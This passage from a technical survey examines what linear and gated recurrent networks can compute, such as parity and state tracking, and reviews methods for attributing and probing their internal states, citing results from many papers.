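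*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) reports similar figures for an earlier recurrent layer, Gated Slot Attention. On the easiest needle test, the purely recurrent model's accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent at the shortest of four lengths to 18.2 per cent at the longest. The model with a sliding window scored 100 per cent at the two shortest lengths and 0 at the longest. The window still raised average accuracy across all needle tests and lengths from 25.2 to 44.7 per cent.

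Full attention layers can restore recall over much longer texts. In the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), a hybrid of linear and full attention found 99.38 per cent of the needles in texts of 128,000 tokens, on a test that required finding several at once. A model with full attention throughout found 95.62 per cent. The hybrids of Sun and colleagues did far worse on much shorter texts, so model size and training evidently matter as well as the type of layer. When a hybrid finds the needle, its attention layers may have retrieved it directly from the text, so tracing the recurrent states would not show where the answer came from.

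## Computations that a gated weighted sum cannot carry out

A network can store all its inputs and still be unable to compute something simple from them. So the fourth premise, that simplification loses little, also depends on what the simplified units can compute. The standard test is parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, where each input updates a condition and the network has to output the final condition. Following a chess game from its list of moves is a harder case.

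### Flipping a sign

A state with a single number can solve parity by multiplication alone:

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad a(0) = 1, \quad a(1) = -1, \quad h_0 = 1$$

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state takes the values −1, −1, 1 and −1 in turn. It is 1 when the count of ones so far is even and −1 when the count is odd, for a string of any length.

A forget gate cannot flip the sign of the state, because it multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1. Adding content at each step does not help if the gates and the content depend only on the current input. On a long run of ones, such a unit repeats the same update, for example $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 1$. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and approaches 10. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the state eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

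The sign-flipping network poses the same problem for tracing as the idealised bracket counter. No input adds any content, so the decomposition attributes the whole result to $h_0$, even though $h_0$ is the same for every string and changing any one bit would reverse the answer.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the inputs do contribute. The state starts at 0, and each input of 1 flips the state's sign and then adds 1, so the state alternates between 0 and 1. After four ones, the contributions are −1, 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 0. Deleting any one of the four would raise the final state to 1, so they all have the same effect even though their contributions differ in sign.

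The two networks are the same network in different coordinates. If $h$ is the state of the second, $1 - 2h$ is the state of the first. Whether any of the state is attributed to the inputs depends on which state we represent as zero.

A third solution keeps the trace perfect. The state counts the ones, and a non-linear read-out checks whether the count is even. Each 1 adds exactly 1 to the state, so removing it lowers the state by the same amount. But the trace covers only the count, from which the read-out computes the parity. Grazzi and colleagues point out that the count eventually outgrows the available precision and that the read-out has to learn a function that changes value each time the count rises by 1.

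*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) proves that one linear layer can store a sequence of limited length without loss, and that a non-linear network applied to its state can then approximate any sufficiently regular function of that sequence. The impossibility results for parity therefore concern strings of arbitrary length and models with limited precision. A model to which they apply can still compute parity correctly for every eight-bit string.

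### Which linear recurrences can solve parity

The general condition concerns the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which multiplies the old state at each step. When a matrix only scales a vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. In a gated unit the transition matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are the forget-gate values.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if the transition matrix in some layer has, for some input, an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn had proved this for diagonal matrices earlier in 2024. Such networks therefore cannot solve parity at every length if they are built from the minGRU, the first version of the SRU or Mamba in its usual form, even with non-linear layers between the recurrent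 ones.

The remedy is to replace each gate value $s$ with $2s - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues made this change to Mamba and an equivalent one to DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 is perfect, and each score is the best of three runs.

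| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Negative numbers do not help with every cycle. Multiplying repeatedly by −1 alternates between two states, so it cannot count in threes. Doing that takes something like a rotation by 120 degrees, which has complex eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two requires transition matrices whose product has a non-real eigenvalue, which is impossible if the matrices are real and diagonal.

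Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* that a network with diagonal matrices can compute parity only if a single layer has coefficients that both depend on the input and can be negative. Mamba's coefficients depend on the input but are never negative. S4D, an older state-space layer, has fixed coefficients that can be negative or complex. Stacking the two therefore does not work. A fixed coefficient of −1 flips the state at every step, including at the zeros, so the state tracks the length of the string.

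In their experiment, models trained on strings of 8 bits were tested on strings of up to 10,000 bits. S4D, Mamba and the combination all scored at least 99.7 per cent in training but 50 per cent, the same as chance, on longer strings. A plain recurrent network scored 100 per cent on both.

This inability seems to matter little for ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that widening the range of eigenvalues left general performance about the same but improved predictions on code and mathematics.

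### A hierarchy of bilinear updates

Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, remove the additive terms from the update, leaving $h_t = A_x h_{t-1}$, where each entry of the matrix $A_x$ is a linear function of the current input. This update is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the state and in the input separately. When the inputs are symbols, the model is the input-switched network of Foerster and colleagues without its offset vectors.

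Restricting the matrix saves parameters but reduces what the network can track:

| Transition matrix | What it can track |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | any finite-state machine, that is, any system with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them |
| Rotations in fixed planes | addition modulo any number, and other operations whose order does not matter |
| Diagonal, positive or negative | parity |
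| Diagonal, never negative (Mamba) | not even parity |

The diagonal version can learn parity for all lengths from two examples, one even and one odd, when its coefficients are random and frozen and only a linear read-out is trained. With $H$ entries in the state, the chance of failure is $2^{-H}$.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained models on sequences of 2 to 10 items and tested them on sequences of 500. The unrestricted model scored 1.00 on addition modulo every number they tried, up to 50. An LSTM scored at least 0.98 up to modulo 10 but failed at 25 and 50. Mamba never exceeded 0.02 on modular addition, but it scored 0.99 on randomly generated machines with three states. In such machines, an input can lead to the same state from different starting states, so the distant past may matter less.

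Another experiment tested the effect of putting added terms back into the models. The rotation model scored at least 0.98 on addition modulo 2 to 25 without any added terms, but at most 0.01 with a term that depended on the input. The unrestricted model did equally well with or without such terms.

The rotation model therefore did the task only when every input's contribution was zero by design, which would leave a weighted-sum trace empty.

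The drawback of the unrestricted version is its size. With 256 entries in both the state and the input, one layer needs 16.8 million parameters for its transitions.

### When the gates read the state

These proofs assume that the coefficients do not depend on the state. They therefore do not cover the additive, twin-gated and lightweight networks or the 2018 version of the SRU. In fact, an additive unit with a single entry can solve parity. Let the content be the bit $x_t$ itself, and set

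$$i_t = \sigma(10 - 20\,c_{t-1}), \qquad f_t = \sigma(20 - 40\,x_t), \qquad c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t$$

When the bit is 0, the forget gate is almost exactly 1 and there is nothing to write, so the state stays as it was. When the bit is 1, the forget gate closes and erases the old state. The input gate then writes a 1 if the old state was 0 and writes almost nothing if it was 1. Rounded to whole numbers, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 gives:

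| Bit | Input gate | Forget gate | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither gate is ever negative. The state flips because the input gate depends on the old state, so a high old state leads to a low new one. In the twin-gated example with inputs 2 and 0, the same kind of dependence made the slope of the new state negative.

For the same reason, an input's contribution can differ from its effect. The decomposition attributes the final state entirely to the last bit, although removing either of the other two ones would also reverse the answer. After two ones the state is 0, and neither has contributed anything. An additive unit can exceed the limits on linear recurrences, but only through the dependence that its contributions do not include.

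The example shows only that a solution exists. Training may not find it, and the example does not establish whether the twin-gated and lightweight units also have one.

### What linear recurrences give up for parallel training

A computer can run a linear recurrence in parallel because its steps can be merged. Two steps with coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ and added terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ combine into

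$$h_2 = a_2 a_1\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which has the same form as a single step. The computer can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 steps. This shortcut fails if the coefficients depend on the state.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the trade-off behind this speed by measuring how many operations must follow one another when hardware is unlimited. For a Transformer, the number grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and for linear recurrences it grows only slightly faster. For non-linear recurrent networks with modest precision, it probably grows with the square of the logarithm. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 16 to 20, and its square is about 256 to 400.

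Under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, non-linear networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot. In one such problem, the network receives a sorted list of one-way links between numbered points, with at most one link leaving each point, and has to decide whether a path leads from one given point to another. It could do so by storing the current point and following any link that starts there. This requires comparing each input with the state, so the update has to depend on both together.

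Merrill and colleagues trained several networks on graphs of up to 100 points, and all did well at those sizes. On graphs of 101 to 300 points, the non-linear network stayed nearly perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 (another linear recurrence) and a Transformer became much less accurate.

Linear recurrences also differ in what they can compute. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 learned to multiply long chains of 3 × 3 matrices, which Mamba and the Transformer could not do reliably. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can mix the entries of the state because their transition matrices are not diagonal. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) describes networks whose transition matrices can be set anywhere between diagonal and full, trading speed for the ability to mix entries.

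### The delta rule and its matrix weights

Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, has transition matrices of this richer kind. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write its update, which erases under a key before writing there, in a form that shows them:

$$S_t = G_t\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top, \qquad G_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

Here $G_t$ is the transition matrix. For a key of length 1, the matrix in brackets multiplies anything stored along that key by $1 - \beta_t$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With $\beta_t = 1$, it erases the old value. If $\beta_t$ could reach 2, the matrix would flip the old value's sign. Grazzi and colleagues used this to make DeltaNet solve parity.

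Starting from zero, the state unrolls into

$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} G_t\,G_{t-1}\cdots G_{j+1}\,\beta_j\,k_j v_j^\top$$

The sum is still exact, but the weights are now products of matrices, and they depend on the keys of all later tokens. Mamba-2 has no erasing step in its update, so it only multiplies each old entry by the later values of $\alpha$.

The weights become readable again at the output. When a query $q_t$ reads the state, each earlier value receives a single number:

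$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \beta_j\,q_t^\top G_t\cdots G_{j+1}\,k_j$$

That gives one table for each head, as in a Transformer and unlike in Mamba, which has one for each channel. But the numbers are harder to interpret than attention weights. Take three tokens with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) again, and let every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be 1. A query of (1, 0) returns $v_3$ alone, because the third token has overwritten the first. A query of (0.6, 0.8) returns

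$$-0.384\,v_1 + 0.64\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3$$

The first value now has a negative weight, left over from the correction that the second token made when it overwrote part of the first.

Without the second token, the same query would return only $0.6\,v_3$. The second token is therefore responsible for both $0.64\,v_2$ and $-0.384\,v_1$, but the table lists only $0.64\,v_2$ as its contribution. As with the SRU and the minGRU, skipping a token also undoes its erasure.

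Under the delta rule, one can avoid matrix weights by treating the correction, $v_j$ minus what the state returned for $k_j$, as the content. The weights are then simple products of forget gates, but each content depends on earlier tokens, as in an LSTM. The delta rule therefore does not allow both simple weights and contents that are independent of earlier tokens.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace the single number $\beta_t$ with separate gates for erasing and writing. A token whose write gate is closed adds nothing to the sum but can still erase what earlier tokens stored. DeltaTrace could give such a token credit, which the weighted sum cannot do. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, their layer did better overall than Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, especially at retrieving items from long texts.

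### How little non-linearity may be enough

In almost-linear recurrent networks, most units are linear and only $P$ apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Brenner and colleagues introduced these networks in 2024 to model chaotic systems, and found that surprisingly few non-linear units were enough.

As Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, write the update, it is

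$$z_{t+1} = (A + W D(c_t))\,z_t + h$$

where $c_t$ is a code of $P$ bits recording which ReLU units are positive, and $D(c_t)$ is a diagonal matrix that switches the others off. The update is linear for as long as the code stays the same. Networks that receive inputs have one further term, a linear map of the current input.

Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, varied $P$ across a range of tasks:

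| Task | No non-linear units | With non-linear units |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | about as accurate as with 100 | no significant gain |
| Repeating 8 symbols after 200 empty steps | better than chance but unreliable | one often gives perfect recall |
| Adding two marked numbers in a stream | provably impossible | one cuts the error by orders of magnitude |
| Responding to a stimulus according to an earlier cue | chance | one gives near-perfect accuracy |
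| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | two solved | one improves nearly all |
| SCAN, turning commands into actions | 20 to 30 per cent correct | 32 in each half give over 99.9 per cent |

In the copying task, Brenner and Koppe saw that the single non-linear unit switched the network between two linear regimes, one for reading and repeating the symbols and one for holding them during the delay. Networks with only non-linear units did worst on this task. With 20 training examples for each of the eleven tasks, networks with one to eight non-linear units did best, but with 500 examples the fully non-linear networks did better than they did.

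"Linear" here means that the coefficients are fixed. Such a network cannot do the addition task because it can only add the mark and the number, not multiply them. A minGRU-like unit with separate gates would avoid this problem because the mark could open its input gate. The table therefore overstates the limitations of a linear recurrence with input-dependent coefficients.

Unlike units with sigmoid gates, these networks can be traced exactly when changing an input leaves every code in the sequence the same. Both runs then use the same matrices, so the frozen coefficients give the exact effect on the state. Comparing a few bits at each step shows whether a code changed and, if so, at which step. When a code does change, the trace fails in the usual way. The weights are still products of full matrices, so they mix the entries of the state.

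Tamura and Tanaka (2026) prove in *From Redundancy to Minimality* that, under certain conditions, a network needs at least $Q$ linear regimes, and so at least $\log_2 Q$ non-linear units, to reproduce a system with $Q$ fixed points (states in which the system would stay forever). One of their test systems has five fixed points, so it needs at least three non-linear units. Networks that start at the minimum size often fail to learn such systems. Tamura and Tanaka had more success training a larger network first, then making selected units linear and retraining it.

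### Training non-linear units in parallel

The need for speed no longer forces designers to use linear recurrences. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, trained non-linear GRUs and LSTMs with about 7 billion parameters by computing all the states of a sequence together:

1. Start with a guess for every state.
2. Replace each non-linear step by its best linear approximation around the current guess.
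3. Solve the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, which gives a better guess.
4. Repeat until the states stop changing.

This procedure is Newton's method, which in the worst case needs as many rounds as the sequence has steps. For the units tested, three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states one by one. This is consistent with Merrill and colleagues, who cite a proof that on systems that behave predictably, the method takes time proportional to the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length.

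To keep the linear approximations cheap, Danieli and colleagues made the matrices that act on the previous state diagonal, so each entry of the state evolves separately. Feed-forward layers then mix the entries. The results for parity come from models with a single recurrent or attention layer:

| Model | Perplexity at about 7 billion parameters | Parity, single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 51% |
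| LSTM, adapted | 9.16 | 100% |
| GRU, adapted | 9.19 | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 53% |

Mamba-2 predicts text best even though it does no better than chance on parity, so an inability to track state is evidently not what limits perplexity at this scale.

The adapted GRU and LSTM do not unroll into a sum of inputs, because their content vectors depend non-linearly on the previous state. But the same method could train some of the simplified units. The lightweight network of Zhang and Sennrich already updates each entry separately, as the method requires, and its identity version unrolls into an exact sum. Danieli and colleagues warn that one has to check how many rounds each new unit needs.

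## Building a traceable network compared with analysing an ordinary one

Non-linear units can now be quick to train too, so designers need a reason other than training speed to choose a simplified unit. According to the fifth premise, one such reason is that a network built to be traceable is easier to understand than an ordinary network analysed after training.

The advantage of building a traceable network is that the explanation is part of the computation. An additive network computes its state by summing the contributions of its inputs, so anyone can read them off without estimating anything. Methods applied after training don't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that these methods explain a model that wasn't trained to make the explanation valid. Two models with the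 same accuracy can also yield contradictory explanations of the same input, so even a correct analysis may describe something specific to one training run.

The reasons for analysing an ordinary network after training are mostly practical, since this does not reduce the model's accuracy and works on models people already use. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, add that attention weights do not show which class a word counts towards, whereas attributions can be computed separately for each class. The predictions of an ordinary LSTM or GRU can also be split into one term per word without changing the network.

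### Exact splits of an ordinary LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, give two such splits. A classifier's score for a class is a linear map of the final output, $h_T = o_T \circ \tanh(c_T)$, so it is enough to split $h_T$. The first split credits word $j$ with the change in the squashed cell when the network read it:

$$o_T \circ \big(\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})\big)$$

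These terms sum to $h_T$ because everything else cancels. To allow for forgetting, the second split multiplies each cell state by all the later forget gates before applying the tanh, and then takes the same differences.

Du and colleagues work with the outputs directly:

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_t - \alpha_t \circ h_{t-1}) \circ \alpha_{t+1} \circ \cdots \circ \alpha_T$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old output that is kept at step $t$. In a GRU it is the update gate. In an LSTM it is approximated by $f_t \circ o_t / o_{t-1}$, which leaves out the tanh around the cell.

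Take an LSTM with one cell and two words, and suppose the output gates are so close to 1 that we can ignore them. The cell is 0.8 after the first word. The second word brings a forget gate of 0.5 and adds 0.6, so the cell ends at 1.0 and the output is tanh(1.0), or 0.76. The output can be divided in at least four ways:

| Split | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and Szlam, without forgetting | 0.66 | 0.10 |
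| Murdoch and Szlam, with forgetting | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Du and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| With forgetting, averaged over both orders of adding the words | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Every row adds up to 0.76, yet the first word's share ranges from 40 to 87 per cent. The formula of Du and colleagues shows why an exact total does little to show whether the shares are right. Its intermediate terms cancel for any values of $\alpha_t$, including approximate ones. Setting every $\alpha_t$ to 1 gives plain differences between successive outputs, a method Du and colleagues reject because it ignores forgetting. The sum is also exact when every $\alpha_t$ is set to 0, which gives all the credit to the last word.

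Choosing between the splits therefore requires other evidence. Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases with consistently high scores, then classified reviews by looking only for those phrases. The LSTM classified 95.3 per cent of Yelp business reviews correctly. Using phrases from the split with forgetting gave 86.5 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for the split without forgetting and 65.0 per cent for gradients. On film reviews, which are much shorter, the split without forgetting did slightly better, with 77.4 per cent against 76.2 per cent for the split with forgetting.

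A simplified unit gives a reason to prefer one split of its state. In an additive network, setting $\alpha_t$ to the forget gate leaves $i_t \circ W_c x_t$ as the term for word $t$, and the content $W_c x_t$ comes only from that word. The same choice in a GRU leaves a content vector that already mixes in earlier words.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tackle that mixing. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes a phrase chosen by the user and splits every state of an ordinary LSTM into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma$ that involves anything else. It runs forward through the text:

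1. Both parts start at zero.
2. At each word, the input to a gate is a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ parts of the previous output, and the offset. The method divides the gate's value between these terms. For each term, it averages the increase that the term causes over all the orders in which one could add the terms. It divides the content vector in the same way.
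3. The cell update multiplies gates by contents, and gates by the old cell. With every factor now a sum, these products multiply out into many small ones. A small product goes to $\beta$ if all its factors come from the phrase, or from the phrase and an offset. Otherwise it goes to $\gamma$.
4. Adding up the products gives the two parts of the new cell. The method divides the tanh of the cell between them and multiplies both by the output gate.
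5. After the last word, the classifier's weights turn $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

Suppose that, when the network reads "good" after "not", the input gate is 0.6, of which "good" accounts for 0.4 and "not" for 0.2. The content is 0.5, made up of 0.7 from "good" and −0.2 from "not". What enters the cell is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which multiplies out as follows:

| | Content from "good" (0.7) | Content from "not" (−0.2) |
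|---|---|---|
| Gate from "good" (0.4) | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Gate from "not" (0.2) | 0.14 | −0.04 |

$\beta$ is 0.28 if the chosen phrase is "good", −0.04 if it is "not", and 0.30 if it is "not good". The two single-word scores add up to 0.24, and the remaining 0.06 comes from interaction between the words. For any one phrase, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up exactly to the output, but the scores of separate words need not. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses these interactions to measure how strongly an LSTM ties words together. It also warns that the method can't compute a word's exact impact on the prediction.

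Several of the rules are matters of choice. Murdoch and colleagues average over different orders of the terms because the terms have no natural order. They put the offset first in every order because this improved the results, and they don't divide the output gate because they found no improvement from doing so.

Contextual decomposition can find effects of phrases that a list of word scores misses. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the rival methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Its word scores correlated at 0.76 with the weights of a simple word-counting classifier on film reviews. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because that classifier, unlike the LSTM, ignores word order.

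### Addition and subtraction

A stricter test requires a task where the correct attribution is known. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two marked numbers in a longer sequence. The first number's score should rise in step with the number. In subtraction, the second number's score should fall as the number rises. All other inputs should score zero.

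One of the methods they tested was the version of relevance propagation from *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017). Where a gate multiplies a signal, this version gives all the relevance to the signal, which amounts to decomposing an ordinary LSTM with its gates held fixed. A rival rule splits the relevance equally between the signal and the gate.

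Of the seven methods they compared, four passed on addition, and giving half to the gate was among the three that failed. These are the results of five of them on subtraction, averaged over 50 networks:

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal −1) | Share of scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
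| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Setting an input to zero | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Relevance, half to the gate | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |

Contextual decomposition failed, perhaps because the gates were nearly fully open or closed, which makes it inaccurate to divide them into separate shares. Even setting an input to zero and running the network again gave poor scores. Every training example had two marked numbers, and the network behaved oddly when one was missing. This method correctly measures how the network responds to a change, but here the changed input was unlike anything in training.

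The methods ranked differently on film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words and put the loss of accuracy on a scale where removing words at random scores 0 and removing them in order of their measured effect scores 100. The method that gives all the relevance to the signal scored 97, and contextual decomposition scored 92. Gradient times input, which had passed the subtraction test, scored only 66.

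So, at least on these tasks, a method that takes one forward and one backward pass can trace an ordinary LSTM about as well as direct measurement allows. The subtraction result may not hold for larger networks, because the scores got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells.

### Credit for the gates

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, also tried the other approach and simplified the unit to make relevance propagation easier. One of their cells is simpler than the additive network:

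$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \circ z_t\\
y_t &= a' \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are fixed scaling factors. The cell forgets nothing, the content is always positive, and only the content depends on the current input. The state is an exact sum with one term for each input, the weights never shrink, and no two terms can cancel.

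This network was trained to predict the final reward in a small game. A player walks along a line and collects coins, which count only if the player has already picked up a moneybag. When all the relevance went to the signal, the coins got credit but picking up the moneybag got none, although the reward would have been zero without it. When the gates got a share of the relevance, the moneybag got credit too. The network had stored that the player held the bag, and this opened the input gate of the part that counted coins.

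The comparison covers only example sequences from one game, but it shows that simplifying the cell does not remove the need to choose a rule for dividing relevance between gate and input. The cell update shows exactly what each input added to the state, but it is still uncertain which inputs were responsible for the gates. The better rule also differed between the two networks. Giving half the relevance to the gate was close to useless on the ordinary LSTM, but in the simplified cell it found the event that the other rule missed.

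### Probes and their controls

Attributions list inputs, but to learn what information a state holds, researchers commonly use probes. They run a trained network on many texts, save its hidden states, train a small classifier to predict some property from those states, and test the classifier on new texts.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) applies probes to a GRU that had learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions with brackets. The researchers specified which quantities the state should contain under different strategies, then tested which of them a probe could recover. The GRU's states roughly matched a cumulative strategy, in which the network keeps a running total as it reads, and a table of contributions would not have shown this.

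But a probe with enough parameters may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the states. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check, which is to give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited something irrelevant.

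The control assumes that the states contain nothing about the random labels. But each word keeps the same random label throughout, so a state that identifies the word also determines its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the probe itself learned very little.

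Newer controls test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls.

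The standard objection to probes, which applies even with perfect controls, is that a probe may read information the network does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares networks trained on tasks that require a property, such as the tense of a verb, with networks trained on tasks that do not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the property from the states and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model relied on a property.

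Probes therefore have much the same limitation as fixed-gate contributions. Both describe what a state contains, but showing how those contents affect the network's behaviour requires an intervention.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Most probes and interventions also assume that a network stores each piece of information along its own direction in the state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that some GRUs do not store information this way. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them, so the state at the end of the input has to hold the whole sequence. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units all learned the task, repeating at least 95 per cent of sequences without error.

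To find out how, Csordás and colleagues edited that state and checked whether the network then repeated a correspondingly edited sequence. They tested three hypotheses:

- **One direction set per position.** They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence.
- **One direction set per neighbouring pair.** This was the same procedure, with each set of dimensions holding two adjacent tokens.
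- **One magnitude per position.** They learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. To change a token, they subtracted its vector and added the new one, both multiplied by the scale for that position.

The table gives the share of edits that worked:

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
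| Directions for pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitudes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude edits worked. These networks gradually close all their input gates as they read, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

Suppose token a is (1, 0), token b is (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b then gives the state (1, 0.11). The network outputs the dominant token, a, and receives it back as its next input, so it can subtract a. This leaves (0, 0.11), in which b is dominant. To read the third token without first removing the others, a probe would have to extract the hundredths digit, which no weighted sum of the entries can do. In the 64-unit networks, linear probes and small neural networks that predicted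 the whole sequence at once failed, while probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded.

The larger networks are big enough to use a separate set of directions for each position, and they do. The magnitude edits still work on them, probably because their gates also close in order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of storage suits reading a list back in order and may not occur in more realistic tasks.

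The onion state is a weighted sum of token vectors, and an additive network could store a sequence in the same way. Each token's contribution to the state would be exact, and the contributions would show the pattern that the linear probes missed. But the weights would not measure importance, because the ninth token would have a small weight even though the network has to repeat it as accurately as the first.

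### Steering Mamba and locating a mechanism in it

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to state-space models. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Mamba that limit its performance. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder usually has far more features than the model has dimensions, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. Mohan and colleagues instead compressed 768 dimensions into 230 to get a compact summary.

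They then found a layer where activity seemed to pass through a bottleneck, and picked the components that varied most with Mamba's step size, the quantity that sets how strongly each token overwrites the state. They kept those whose removal made predictions worse and multiplied them by 5 or 2 while the model ran. This improved results by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, without retraining.

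The gain shows that the analysis led to something useful. It is weaker evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because the selection kept 668 of the layer's 768 components, and amplifying 87 per cent of a layer is not very different from amplifying all of it.

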